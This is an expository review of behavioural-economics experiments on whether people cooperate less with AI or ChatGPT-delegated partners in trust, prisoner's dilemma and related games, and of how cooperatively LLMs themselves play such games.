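The gap is largest among second players in Trust, who already knew that the first player had cooperated and so did not have to predict their partner's choice. Three quarters of them shared the money with a person, but only a third did with the AI. First players, who could gain from cooperating only if their partner cooperated in return, trusted the AI as readily as a person.

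In the prisoner's dilemma, 36% of people cooperated with the AI, compared with 49% who cooperated with a person. Lower expectations of the AI may explain a small part of this gap. The counts imply that 45% would have cooperated with the AI if people had treated it exactly as they treated a human about whom they had made the same prediction. Slightly lower expectations therefore account for about 4 of the 13 points, and a greater readiness to defect against the AI even when predictions were the same accounts for the other 9.

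Chicken gives a cleaner test, because mistrust should make people cooperate more. A selfish player who expects the partner to defect does better by cooperating, which earns 20 points instead of 0. People cooperated less often with the AI than with a person, though they should have cooperated more often if they had thought the AI was more selfish.

The statistical evidence is much stronger for Trust than for the two simultaneous games. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which are tests for a difference in the predicted direction only. The p-values were 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken, and a two-tailed test would roughly double them, to about the usual 0.05 threshold. For the second players in Trust, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in a million experiments. The finding that people expected equal cooperation from humans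 and the AI also has a wide margin of error. With about 100 people in each group, the true share expecting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could have been some 20 points lower for the AI. But in Trust and Chicken, people predicted slightly more cooperation from the AI, so the five rows together give little sign of general mistrust.

### An illustration with expectations and guilt

A simple model, not estimated from data, illustrates how low expectations and weak concern for the partner can lead to the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, q is the player's estimate of the chance that the partner cooperates, and g is the guilt, in points, that the player would feel after defecting on a partner who had cooperated.

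Cooperating is worth 8q on average, since it pays 8 if the partner cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth 10q + 5(1 − q), minus the expected guilt of qg. The player cooperates if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

qg ≥ 2q + 5(1 − q).

The right-hand side is the expected gain from defecting, which is 2 points against a cooperator and 5 against a defector. At q = 0.8 the expected gain is 2.6 points, so g must be at least 3.25.

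Suppose a player gives every partner an 80% chance of cooperating, and would feel guilt worth 4 points for defecting on a person but only 1 point for defecting on a machine. This player cooperates with the person and defects on the machine. Suppose a second player would feel 4 points of guilt in both cases, but gives the person an 80% chance of cooperating and the machine only 60%. The guilt needed for this player to cooperate with the machine rises to about 5.3 points, so the second player also defects only on the machine. A researcher needs the players' predictions as well as their choices to tell the two apart.

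With the payoffs that Karpus and colleagues used, defecting gains a player 30 points whatever the partner does, so the condition becomes qg ≥ 30. For the second player in Trust, q is 1, so guilt worth 30 points (60 cents) is enough. In the simultaneous game, a player who gives the partner an even chance of cooperating needs guilt worth 60 points. If that player's guilt towards people is between 30 and 60 points, they will share with a person in Trust but defect on the same person in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be why the machine penalty was three times as large in Trust. More people cooperated with a human in that game, so more could switch to defecting when the partner was a machine.

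In this model, g stands for anything that makes it unpleasant to exploit a cooperator, including generosity, a dislike of unequal outcomes or respect for a social norm. The model leaves out people who cooperate even when they expect their partner to defect. In the human version of the prisoner's dilemma, 7 of the 41 participants who predicted defection still cooperated.

### Why people might care less about a machine

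According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, Chugunova and Sele's 2022 review of 138 papers found that people respond less emotionally to machines than to other people, make less effort to imagine what the other side is thinking, and cooperate less. These differences depended on how much of the decision was left to the machine. March's 2021 review specifically covers games with computer players. Both reviews predate ChatGPT, so they describe how people treat computers and robots in general.

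Karpus and colleagues measured guilt directly in their ninth experiment, in which 326 people played a new game called Reciprocity. If the first player and then the second player decide to continue, the first player chooses between two stars each and four stars for themselves with none for the partner. Each star was worth 50 cents. The second player can't gain by continuing, so doing so is a pure favour. Among first players who received this favour, 43% returned it when the partner was a person and 22% when it was an AI. The players who took everything reported feeling less guilty if the partner was an AI (p = 0.0003).

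People reported guilt only after they had seen the outcome, and those who exploited a machine may have decided afterwards that it didn't matter. But differences in who chose to exploit their partner might be expected to push the result the other way. Those who exploit a person are presumably the least prone to guilt. More participants exploited the AI, so that group should have included more people who feel guilty easily, yet its average guilt was lower.

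Another possible motive is a wish to beat the machine. Karpus and colleagues tested for this with the stag hunt, where a player can finish ahead of a cooperative partner only by accepting 50 points instead of 100. Few people did this with either partner. Among those who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with the AI, a difference the researchers attribute to lower confidence in the prediction. The test rules out a competitive urge strong enough to make people give up a dollar to win. A milder one could still matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who defects on a cooperator wins and also earns more money.

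People's predictions don't fit the idea that they treat a machine as an extreme outsider. In earlier research with the same kinds of games, people cooperated less with members of other social groups because they expected less cooperation from them. Here, they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human.

Karpus and colleagues suggest a further explanation based on reciprocity. A person who cooperates may have weighed their own interest against the common one and given something up. If people think a machine just carries out its objective, they may see no sacrifice to reciprocate. Participants' stated reasons give this some support. Those who cooperated with an AI were more likely to cite their own interest, while those who cooperated with a person were more likely to cite the interest of both. The experiments didn't vary whether participants saw the machine's choice as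 a sacrifice, so this remains a conjecture.

A much simpler explanation is that exploiting the machine harmed no one, because nobody received its points. In four further experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and told the other half almost nothing about it. All participants played with an AI partner, 422 in Trust and 214 in Chicken. They still exploited the AI in Trust, but the result from Chicken didn't repeat cleanly. Participants cooperated more than before in that game, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic. The replication in Trust doesn't show what people would do if their choice cost a particular person money, because an institution is a remote beneficiary.

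People who care little about a machine might still cooperate with it if they have a material reason to. Makovi and colleagues tested this with nearly 2,000 participants in a repeated public goods game. Letting players only reward or only punish one another increased cooperation with supposed machines, but players still cooperated less with them than with humans. When players could do both, this gap disappeared.

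### The United States and Japan

Karpus and a partly different team repeated two of the games, Trust and the prisoner's dilemma, in Japan between June and August 2021. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares the 600 Japanese participants with the 604 Americans from the earlier experiments. The partner was again a scripted bot, this time set to cooperate at the rates Japanese participants had with one another. The researchers translated the instructions and kept the rest the same.

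| | United States, human / AI | Japan, human / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player cooperated | 75% / 34% | 66% / 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 49% / 36% | 41% / 42% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, expected cooperation | 59% / 51% | 48% / 45% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants treated human and AI partners almost identically. In Trust, they cooperated 10 points less with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They treated the AI better than the Americans did, and higher expectations can't explain this, because in Trust only 70% of the Japanese second players had predicted that the AI would cooperate, compared with 83% of the Americans.

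Guilt followed the same pattern as behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI reported an average of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a person reported an average of 1.5, while Japanese participants reported about the same guilt whether they had exploited a person or the AI. In the illustration's terms, g appears to be lower for machines than for people in the United States and about equal for both in Japan. This evidence is only correlational, and it comes from people who had already defected.

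The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit the AI too, perhaps to a lesser degree. They conclude that people there do not, which is more than the data can support. When they combined the two games, leaving out those with nothing to exploit, 69% of the Japanese participants cooperated with a person and 61% with the AI. By the researchers' own calculation, the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it was real. Their claim that the drop in cooperation with the AI was smaller in Japan than in the United States is better supported, at least in Trust (p = 0.006). In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not significant (p = 0.334).

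The samples also differed in more than country, because the American data came from another online labour market and an earlier period. The researchers mention three possible explanations, none of which they tested: people in Japan are more likely to believe that robots have feelings, may worry more about their reputation, and may be more inclined to imagine a human who benefits from the machine's success.

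### The same game with labels only

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) tested whether the gender attached to a partner changes how people treat it. In July 2023, 402 people in the United Kingdom each played ten one-shot rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same 100, 70, 30 and 0 points and a different partner each time. In eight of the rounds, the screen labelled the partner as a human or an AI bot and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender.

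The partners were only labels. No AI or other person took part, and the computer picked every partner's move at random. Participants read that the bots had learned the game by watching people and playing one another, and that the bots then had to choose a gender.

People cooperated with supposed humans in 50.7% of rounds and with supposed AI bots in 47.8%, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.105). The reasons for defecting differed more. Participants expected their partner to cooperate in 29.9% of the cases where they defected on a supposed human and 41.1% of those where they defected on a supposed AI. Bazazi and colleagues use the term "exploitation" for defecting on a partner who is expected to cooperate.

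These percentages imply that exploitation rose from about 15% of all rounds with humans to 21% with AI, while defection on a partner who was expected to defect fell from about 35% to 31%. The two changes partly cancelled out, so the overall defection rate hardly changed. People can therefore treat machines differently even when the machine penalty is small or absent.

A partner's gender label affected cooperation far more than whether the partner was human or AI. Participants cooperated with 62.2% of humans labelled female and 39.1% of those labelled male. For AI partners, the figures were 55.0% and 40.3%. Cooperation was significantly lower with AI than with humans only for female labels (p = 0.038), and one significant result in four comparisons is weak evidence. Male participants cooperated about 5 percentage points less with AI than with humans, and female participants 1 point less.

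In their summary, Bazazi and colleagues also write that participants distrusted male-labelled bots more than male-labelled humans. But in their detailed results, participants defected out of distrust most often with male-labelled humans.

The small overall gap has several possible causes. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that giving the bots a gender made them seem more human, but the experiment can't test this because every AI partner in the eight labelled rounds had a gender label, even if it said the bot had no gender. Participants may also have doubted that so many human partners could be real in such quick succession, although the researchers added random waiting times to make this more convincing. The label would have had less effect on anyone who thought they were facing a computer either way. The same people also saw both labels, and some may have tried to be consistent. Separately,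 the significance tests wrongly treat each choice as if a different person had made it.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was 13 points in the American sample, 3 in the British one and about zero in the Japanese one. British people do seem to cooperate less with machines in the trust game, however. An experiment by Upadhyaya and Galizzi, cited in the Japanese study, found that people in the United Kingdom exploited cooperative bots. The clearest evidence that people cooperate less with machines comes from games in which they already know that the machine has cooperated. When both sides choose at once, a person can defect out of caution as well as greed, and caution reduces cooperation with humans and machines alike.

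### When the machine earns money for a person

Unlike these experiments, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) gave the machine's winnings to an identifiable person. In a laboratory at Universitat Jaume I in Spain, participants played one-shot and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted as a human and on behalf of one. That description fits a program that reproduces human play and doesn't suggest an LLM.

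People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person in the one-shot games, but less likely to in the repeated games. The researchers report that participants who said they expected cooperation were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human, even though the agent's earnings went to a human.

If this holds up, the absence of a beneficiary can't fully explain exploitation, though the results of the Max Planck project suggest it may be part of the explanation. A human beneficiary could raise g but still leave it below the level that people feel towards a person sitting across the room.

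It is harder to explain why people cooperated less with machines only in the repeated games. Anwar and Georgalos describe the earlier evidence as clearest in one-shot games, and weak concern for the partner should matter most there, because a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Participants may have doubted that an artificial agent would punish them for defecting. It may also be that few people cooperated with anyone in the one-shot games, which left little room for cooperation to fall when the partner was a machine.

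### A partner that is an LLM

All these results concern scripted bots, labels or an agent of unspecified design. Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, used an LLM, one of OpenAI's GPT models. They mainly studied framing, the effect of describing the same payoffs in different words. They adapted an experiment in which people cooperated much less in a sequential prisoner's dilemma when the instructions presented it as a competition. They ran the game with pairs of LLMs, then replaced one player in each pair with a person.

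When two LLMs played each other, the wording had a strong effect, similar to what the researchers expected from earlier experiments with people. When a person played an LLM, the effect was weaker and took a different form. Engel and colleagues conclude that people may behave with other people much as LLMs do with other LLMs, but that people and LLMs may behave differently when they play each other.

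This is only indirect evidence of a machine penalty. The researchers took their benchmark for human pairs from previous experiments, so the mixed pairs don't show how the same participants would have treated a human partner. An LLM also responds to what it reads about the game and the opponent, so if a mixed pair cooperates less, the person, the model or both may have changed their behaviour.

Anwar and Georgalos write that people cooperate less when they know they are facing an AI, citing a later version of this work and an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues on LLMs that decide for other people. In their own repeated games, Anwar and Georgalos found no such drop once people could talk with the LLM.

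About half of the American participants in the 2021 experiments, who had probably never used a chatbot like ChatGPT, predicted that the AI would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The people He and colleagues surveyed in 2025 predicted much the same for the chatbot GPT-4o. It in fact seldom cooperated, so someone who defected in the hope of exploiting it would usually have found that it had defected too.

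## What changes when an LLM decides on another person's behalf

In many experiments on the machine penalty, nobody received the machine's points. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2025) that people mostly stop caring about a partner's payoff when no human receives it. But someone who lets a chatbot negotiate for them has something to lose. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues had ChatGPT choose for a real participant, who received whatever the choice earned. People still cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was choosing. When they didn't know whether ChatGPT or the other person had chosen, they behaved much as they did towards people.

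### Six versions of the experiment

Dvorak and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. They recruited 2,905 players through Prolific and had another 647 people try to tell ChatGPT's choices from human ones. (Their methods section puts the numbers at 2,947 and 655. The lower figures also appear in the 2024 preprint, so the researchers may have forgotten to update them.)

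The players went through five two-player games, with payoffs in units that the researchers converted to pounds. Three games were simultaneous:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 5 if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. A lone defector got 8 and the partner 1.
- In the stag hunt, each player got 8 if both hunted the stag and 4 if neither did. A lone stag hunter got 1 and the partner 5.
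- In the coordination game, both players picked one of five planets. Each got 5 if they picked the same one and 2 if they didn't.

The other two games were sequential. In the trust game, one player decides whether to send money to the other, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 10 units, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Counting each role separately, there were seven decisions, and every player made each of them twice, once as the person whom ChatGPT could replace and once as that person's partner. Players saw no results while making their decisions, and one randomly drawn interaction determined their pay.

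The researchers collected choices beforehand from the 30 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They gave it the participants' instructions and told it to pretend to be a person. They then involved ChatGPT in three ways.

| | Who decided whether ChatGPT would choose | What the partner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Random takeover | Chance, with a probability of 50% | Make one choice for a human and another for ChatGPT |
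| Transparent delegation | The participant it would represent | Make one choice for a human and another for ChatGPT |
| Opaque delegation | The participant it would represent | Make a single choice without knowing which it was |

Each of these came with and without personalisation, making six groups of about 500 people. In the personalised groups, players first answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. The answers allow 2⁷ = 128 profiles. For each profile, the researchers told ChatGPT to pretend to be a person with those preferences and recorded its choices. Players knew what the questions were for but hadn't yet seen the games, so they could hardly use their answers to gain an advantage.

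### Less cooperation in every game

The table covers the partners in the random and transparent groups, nearly 2,000 people who chose once for each kind of opponent.

| | ChatGPT chose for the other participant | The other participant chose |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 49% | 56% |
| Stag hunt: hunted the stag | 70% | 76% |
| Coordination game: picked Earth, the most common choice | 60% | 69% |

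All three differences have p-values below 0.001. The differences in the sequential games were in the same direction. In the trust game, 74% of players trusted a person with their money and 62% trusted ChatGPT. Players who had received money returned an average of 2.55 units when a person had chosen to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made that choice. In the ultimatum game, offers fell from 4.81 to 4.53 units when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept.

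Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the likeliest explanation, though they say that they cannot pin down the mechanism. The games themselves give some clues. In this stag hunt, if p is the probability that the partner hunts the stag, doing the same pays when

8p + (1 − p) ≥ 5p + 4(1 − p),

which simplifies to p ≥ ½. A player who expects the partner to hunt the stag and still goes for the hare loses 3 units, so greed can't explain why fewer people cooperated with ChatGPT here. Lower expectations can. The same goes for the coordination game, where nobody gains by picking a different planet from the partner's and the drop must come from doubt about what ChatGPT would pick.

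In the trust game, however, players decided what to do if their partner had already trusted them. They didn't have to predict the partner's choice, so mistrust doesn't explain the smaller returns. They either cared a little less about the person behind ChatGPT or felt less need to reward a choice that this person hadn't made. Both motives may have affected choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

The players' ratings fit this mixture. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated ChatGPT's trustworthiness and cooperativeness at 2.08 and people's at 2.25. They rated their own concern for equality at 2.99 when ChatGPT decided for the other person and 3.26 otherwise. They gave these ratings after the games, though, and may have been justifying what they had done. People who had used ChatGPT before reacted no differently from people who hadn't.

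The effects are smaller than those Karpus and colleagues found with scripted bots in the United States, where the gap was 13 points in the prisoner's dilemma and larger in the trust game. The human beneficiary may partly explain this, but the studies also differed in country, payoffs and the description of the machine. As in the Spanish experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, some gap remained even when a person received the winnings.

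### What the reaction costs, and whom

Dvorak and colleagues put each of the seven decisions on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them into a payoff index, on which higher values mean choices that tend to raise the players' payoffs. Without personalisation, the index was 0.69 for choices aimed at people and 0.65 for choices aimed at ChatGPT in the random-takeover group, and 0.71 and 0.63 in the transparent-delegation group. People don't seem to have punished the decision to delegate itself, since they treated ChatGPT about equally well whether chance or the other participant had brought it in (p = 0.253).

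The index is hard to translate into money. It counts a higher minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game as good because it upholds a norm of fairness, although it also leads to more rejections. The result is the same if the index counts it as bad. The preprint, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), reports the loss in payoffs, using simulations of what players would earn if both behaved as they did towards ChatGPT or if both behaved as they did towards people. The average was 5.06 units with behaviour towards people and 4.74 with behaviour towards ChatGPT, a loss of 6%. The loss was 3.2% in the prisoner's dilemma, 7.4% in the stag hunt, 8.7% in the coordination game and about 10% in the ultimatum game.

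But this describes two people who each wrongly believe they are facing ChatGPT. If ChatGPT really makes one of the choices, payoffs also depend on what it chooses, so for the published version the researchers ran a different simulation using its actual choices. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and average payoffs in both games were higher with ChatGPT than when two people played each other. The coordination game was the clear exception, because ChatGPT rarely picked Earth.

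A rough calculation from the published cooperation rates shows who gains and who loses in the prisoner's dilemma.

| | The represented participant earns | The partner earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, each cooperating 56% of the time | 4.37 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| ChatGPT always cooperates, partner cooperates 56% of the time | 3.24 | 6.32 | 4.78 |
| ChatGPT always cooperates, partner cooperates 49% of the time | 2.96 | 6.53 | 4.75 |

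The last two rows isolate the effect of people's reluctance to cooperate with ChatGPT. This reluctance lowers the represented participant's earnings by 0.28 units, but most of that goes to the partner, who gains 0.21, so the pair together loses less than 1%. In the stag hunt, both players lose, because a partner who goes for the hare while ChatGPT hunts the stag gets 5 instead of 8 and leaves the represented participant with 1 instead of 8. By the same kind of calculation, the drop from 76% to 70% lowers the pair's earnings by about 4%.

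These results depend on the model being cooperative. In the survey by He and colleagues, GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma, so people would have been right to be wary of it.

### When the partner doesn't know who chose

With opaque delegation and no personalisation, the payoff index was 0.71, slightly above the 0.69 for players who knew they were facing a person. Players in the opaque groups tended to expect others to delegate, rating the likelihood 2.86 on average on a scale where 2 was neutral, and participants delegated 41% of these decisions. Weighting players' behaviour towards people and towards ChatGPT by that frequency would give an index between 0.67 and 0.68. Players seem to have treated their partners as people, even though they knew ChatGPT might be deciding.

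The design may have exaggerated the contrast. Players in the transparent groups made two choices in the same game, one for when a human was choosing and one for when ChatGPT was. This draws attention to the difference and may suggest that the two deserve different treatment. Players in the opaque groups made only one choice. Another group that knew ChatGPT was choosing, and made only that one choice, would have shown how much of the gap comes from asking for both choices together.

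Participants delegated slightly less when their partner would know about it (38% of the time) than when the partner would not (41%, p = 0.010). The rates were 24% and 28% in the stag hunt, and 51% and 55% for the choice to trust. Open delegation led partners to treat participants worse, and Dvorak and colleagues suggest that participants expected this.

Delegating was often a poor choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Against partners who cooperate 56% of the time, a defector earns 5.8 units on average, while a participant represented by ChatGPT earns about 3. Participants couldn't know this, because the researchers had shown them ChatGPT's answers only to unrelated tasks. Delegating also saved effort, because participants who chose for themselves had to write a short justification. This makes the overall delegation rate of about 40% a weak guide to what people do elsewhere. *The social consequences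 of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes the evidence for actual delegation to LLMs as uneven.

Experiments with programs simpler than LLMs suggest that delegation can also make people behave better. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that people bargain more fairly through an agent they have programmed in advance, apparently because they can't change course in response to what others do. Programming an agent in advance can't help in this way when the game is a single simultaneous choice, because there is nothing to respond to. In one of the group experiments the review covers, delegation left some participants with much more than others, and most said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves.

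Personalisation made no measurable difference to participants' choices or to how often they delegated. With it, the index for choices aimed at ChatGPT was 0.66 and participants delegated 39% of decisions, compared with 0.65 and 40% without it. They thought the personalised ChatGPT represented the other person somewhat better, rating it 1.94 instead of 1.54 out of 4, but that is just below the midpoint. Seven answers about personality may not be enough to predict how someone would play a stag hunt. Dvorak and colleagues note that a model that learns from a person's past decisions might do better.

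The 647 raters earned a bonus if they correctly identified which of two decisions came from ChatGPT. When they saw only the decisions, they did better than chance in only one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. A rater who knew that ChatGPT always cooperates would have scored about 72% if the people in the pairs cooperated 56% of the time. This estimate counts pairs of identical choices as half right, as Dvorak and colleagues did. In the coordination game, raters did worse than chance.

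When the raters also saw a written reason for each decision, they could tell ChatGPT's decisions from people's at a rate better than chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's and often mentioned expected payoffs. This model from early 2023 was therefore easier to recognise by its explanations than by its moves, but this may not be true of current models.

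### When only one player gets advice

People can also consult an LLM and still choose for themselves. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) had 188 people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In 50 pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew which of them had access. The chatbot ran on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The other 44 pairs had no chatbot.

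| | Neither player had a chatbot | Player A had a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Player A cooperated | 48% | 28% |
| Player B cooperated | 36% | 34% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that unequal assistance did not significantly change cooperation. Player A's cooperation rate dropped by 20 points, but chance can produce large differences in groups this small. In the pairs without a chatbot, A and B were in identical positions and still differed by 12 points. Their combined rate was 42%. Compared with that baseline, players with a chatbot cooperated 14 points less and their partners 8 points less. The 8-point gap is about the size of the one Dvorak and colleagues found in a far larger sample. The experiment therefore can't rule out that advice makes people less cooperative, or that people cooperate less with someone who receives it.

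Players without the chatbot rated their opponents as more competitive (0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1) than players with it did (0.56). But these ratings did not differ significantly from those in pairs in which neither player had a chatbot. Participants followed the chatbot's suggestion about 63% of the time, so a model that gave different advice could easily change the result.

### Whether people should know

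A rule that requires disclosing the machine will reduce cooperation if people cooperate less once they know about it. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) made this point in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told about half the participants truthfully which one they were playing with, and told the rest the opposite. The bot used an algorithm called S++, not an LLM. S++ learns during the game which strategies work well.

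People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and 41% with humans, whatever the partner's label. Cooperation between people declined over time, and the bot was better at sustaining it. But people cooperated about 10 percentage points less with a partner they believed to be a bot. This gap was not significant in the first round, but it was from the second round on, and it persisted through 50 rounds of experience. The bot therefore did better than a real person when it passed as human, but lost this advantage when people knew it was a bot.

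Part of the loss came from how the bot adjusted to its partner. S++ starts by targeting the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers this target when the partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for cooperation again. It lowered the target further when people knew it was a bot. The researchers told 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this had no visible effect.

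Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines must decide whether the machines may pass as human. They add that people can decide this only through a general policy, since a machine that asks for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine. They compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing. They concede that the screen also makes the audition fairer, whereas hiding a machine may compromise people's dignity.

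Responding to the study in Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt said people should have a right to know by default in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to measure and that people can easily lose when they pursue efficiency.

The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma add an argument for disclosure. A player who defects on ChatGPT because they know about it earns 8 units instead of 5. Not telling them makes the pair slightly better off, but the person who delegated gains and the uninformed player loses. Secrecy would be worse still with an LLM that usually defects, because it would lead people to cooperate and be exploited. In the stag hunt, both players would have earned more if fewer people had reacted to the disclosure, but also if people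 had learned that ChatGPT always hunted the stag, which requires more disclosure.

Dvorak and colleagues write that transparency had the most pronounced negative effect on payoffs in their study. This is true of their index, but payoffs mostly rose in the simulation with ChatGPT's actual choices. They argue that disclosure rules such as those in the EU's AI Act need support from measures that build public trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

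Their opaque condition also involved no deception, unlike the false labels used in 2019. Players knew that ChatGPT might be choosing and cooperated anyway. This suggests that a general notice that AI may be involved would reduce cooperation only slightly, though it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether AI is involved in a particular case. Because the players never saw any results, the study can't show how they would treat the next partner after learning that the last one had secretly delegated.

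How much disclosure reduces cooperation may depend on how the machine plays. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports the same main results whether or not participants learned that their partner was a machine.

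## How cooperatively LLMs themselves play

In experiments so far, LLMs' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma have varied widely. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT always cooperated on behalf of the people it represented, while GPT-4o cooperated only 10% of the time in the survey by He and colleagues. Researchers have since collected about a million decisions from LLMs playing one another or simple programs. When the game lasts one round and the prompt tells them to score as many points as possible, recent models almost always defect. Many of them cooperate over repeated rounds, but their rates range from under 2% to over 70%. For at least one model, changing only the size of the payoffs shifts the rate by more than 60 percentage points.

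### The generous models of 2023 and 2024

Mei and colleagues (2024) reported high cooperation from OpenAI's chatbots. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) objected that such studies had not checked whether the models understood the game. They quizzed three models on the rules and the history of play, and the models answered most questions with 80% to 100% accuracy. Llama 2 often got the running totals wrong when an earlier version of the prompt left them out.

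The three models played 100-round games against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. All three tended not to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and they readily forgave an opponent that defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the opponent always cooperated.

This generosity lowered the models' scores. A random program doesn't react to its opponent's moves, so cooperating can't make it cooperate more, and always defecting earns the most points. The models' goal, as stated in the prompt, was to earn as many points as possible in the long run. Llama 3 came closer to that goal than Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so the high cooperation of those two may partly reflect a failure to recognize that their opponent was random.

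### In a single round, recent models defect

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four one-shot games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A lone defector got 3 and the partner 0.
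- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. It always pays to go just below the partner, which leads step by step to $2 each.
- In a trust game with simultaneous choices, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.
- In a three-player public goods game, each player can give up a point so that all three get half a point.

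Every model except GPT-4o defected in nearly every trial, and usually in all of them. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it gave nothing in about 80% of cases. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found the same in the prisoner's dilemma with a newer and broader set of nine models. Eight defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

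*CoopEval* instructed each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defects is following instructions, and its defection is poor evidence of selfishness. GPT-4o's higher cooperation rate is also poor evidence of kindness, because Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it correctly identified the dominant choice and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

### Differences between developers and generations

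Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, mostly in repeated games. The models played against copies of themselves, other LLMs, and fixed programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The sample prompt Affonso prints does not give the model a goal. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Developer | Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two Haiku models (the cheaper line) | 39–40% |
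| | Four larger Sonnet and Opus models | 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | 50% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 39% |
| | GPT-4.1 nano | 15% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 6% |
| | GPT-5 nano | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% |

Affonso concludes that a model's developer is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. But cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 54% among OpenAI's models and from 8% to 57% among Google's, so the developer is still a weak predictor of any one model's rate.

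The paper also reports that cooperation fell 33-fold at OpenAI. That figure compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 nano, a smaller kind of model with no counterpart in the GPT-4o generation. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, cooperation fell eightfold, and GPT-5.4 is almost back at the old level. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the rates in the table, the new model would defect in 94% of cases instead of 50%, which is a large increase but not quite a doubling.

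For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. That figure is a poor benchmark for ten-round games, in which a player has a selfish reason to cooperate early on.

### Why competitive play is more uniform

The models differed far less in competitive and coordination games. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 0.06 for coordination, where scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85, and 0.11 for depth of strategic reasoning. Affonso argues that all models learn much the same logic and mathematics from their training text, while each developer's later training shapes how cooperative they are. This fits the clustering of Anthropic's larger models, but Affonso compared finished models and could not vary their training to test the explanation.

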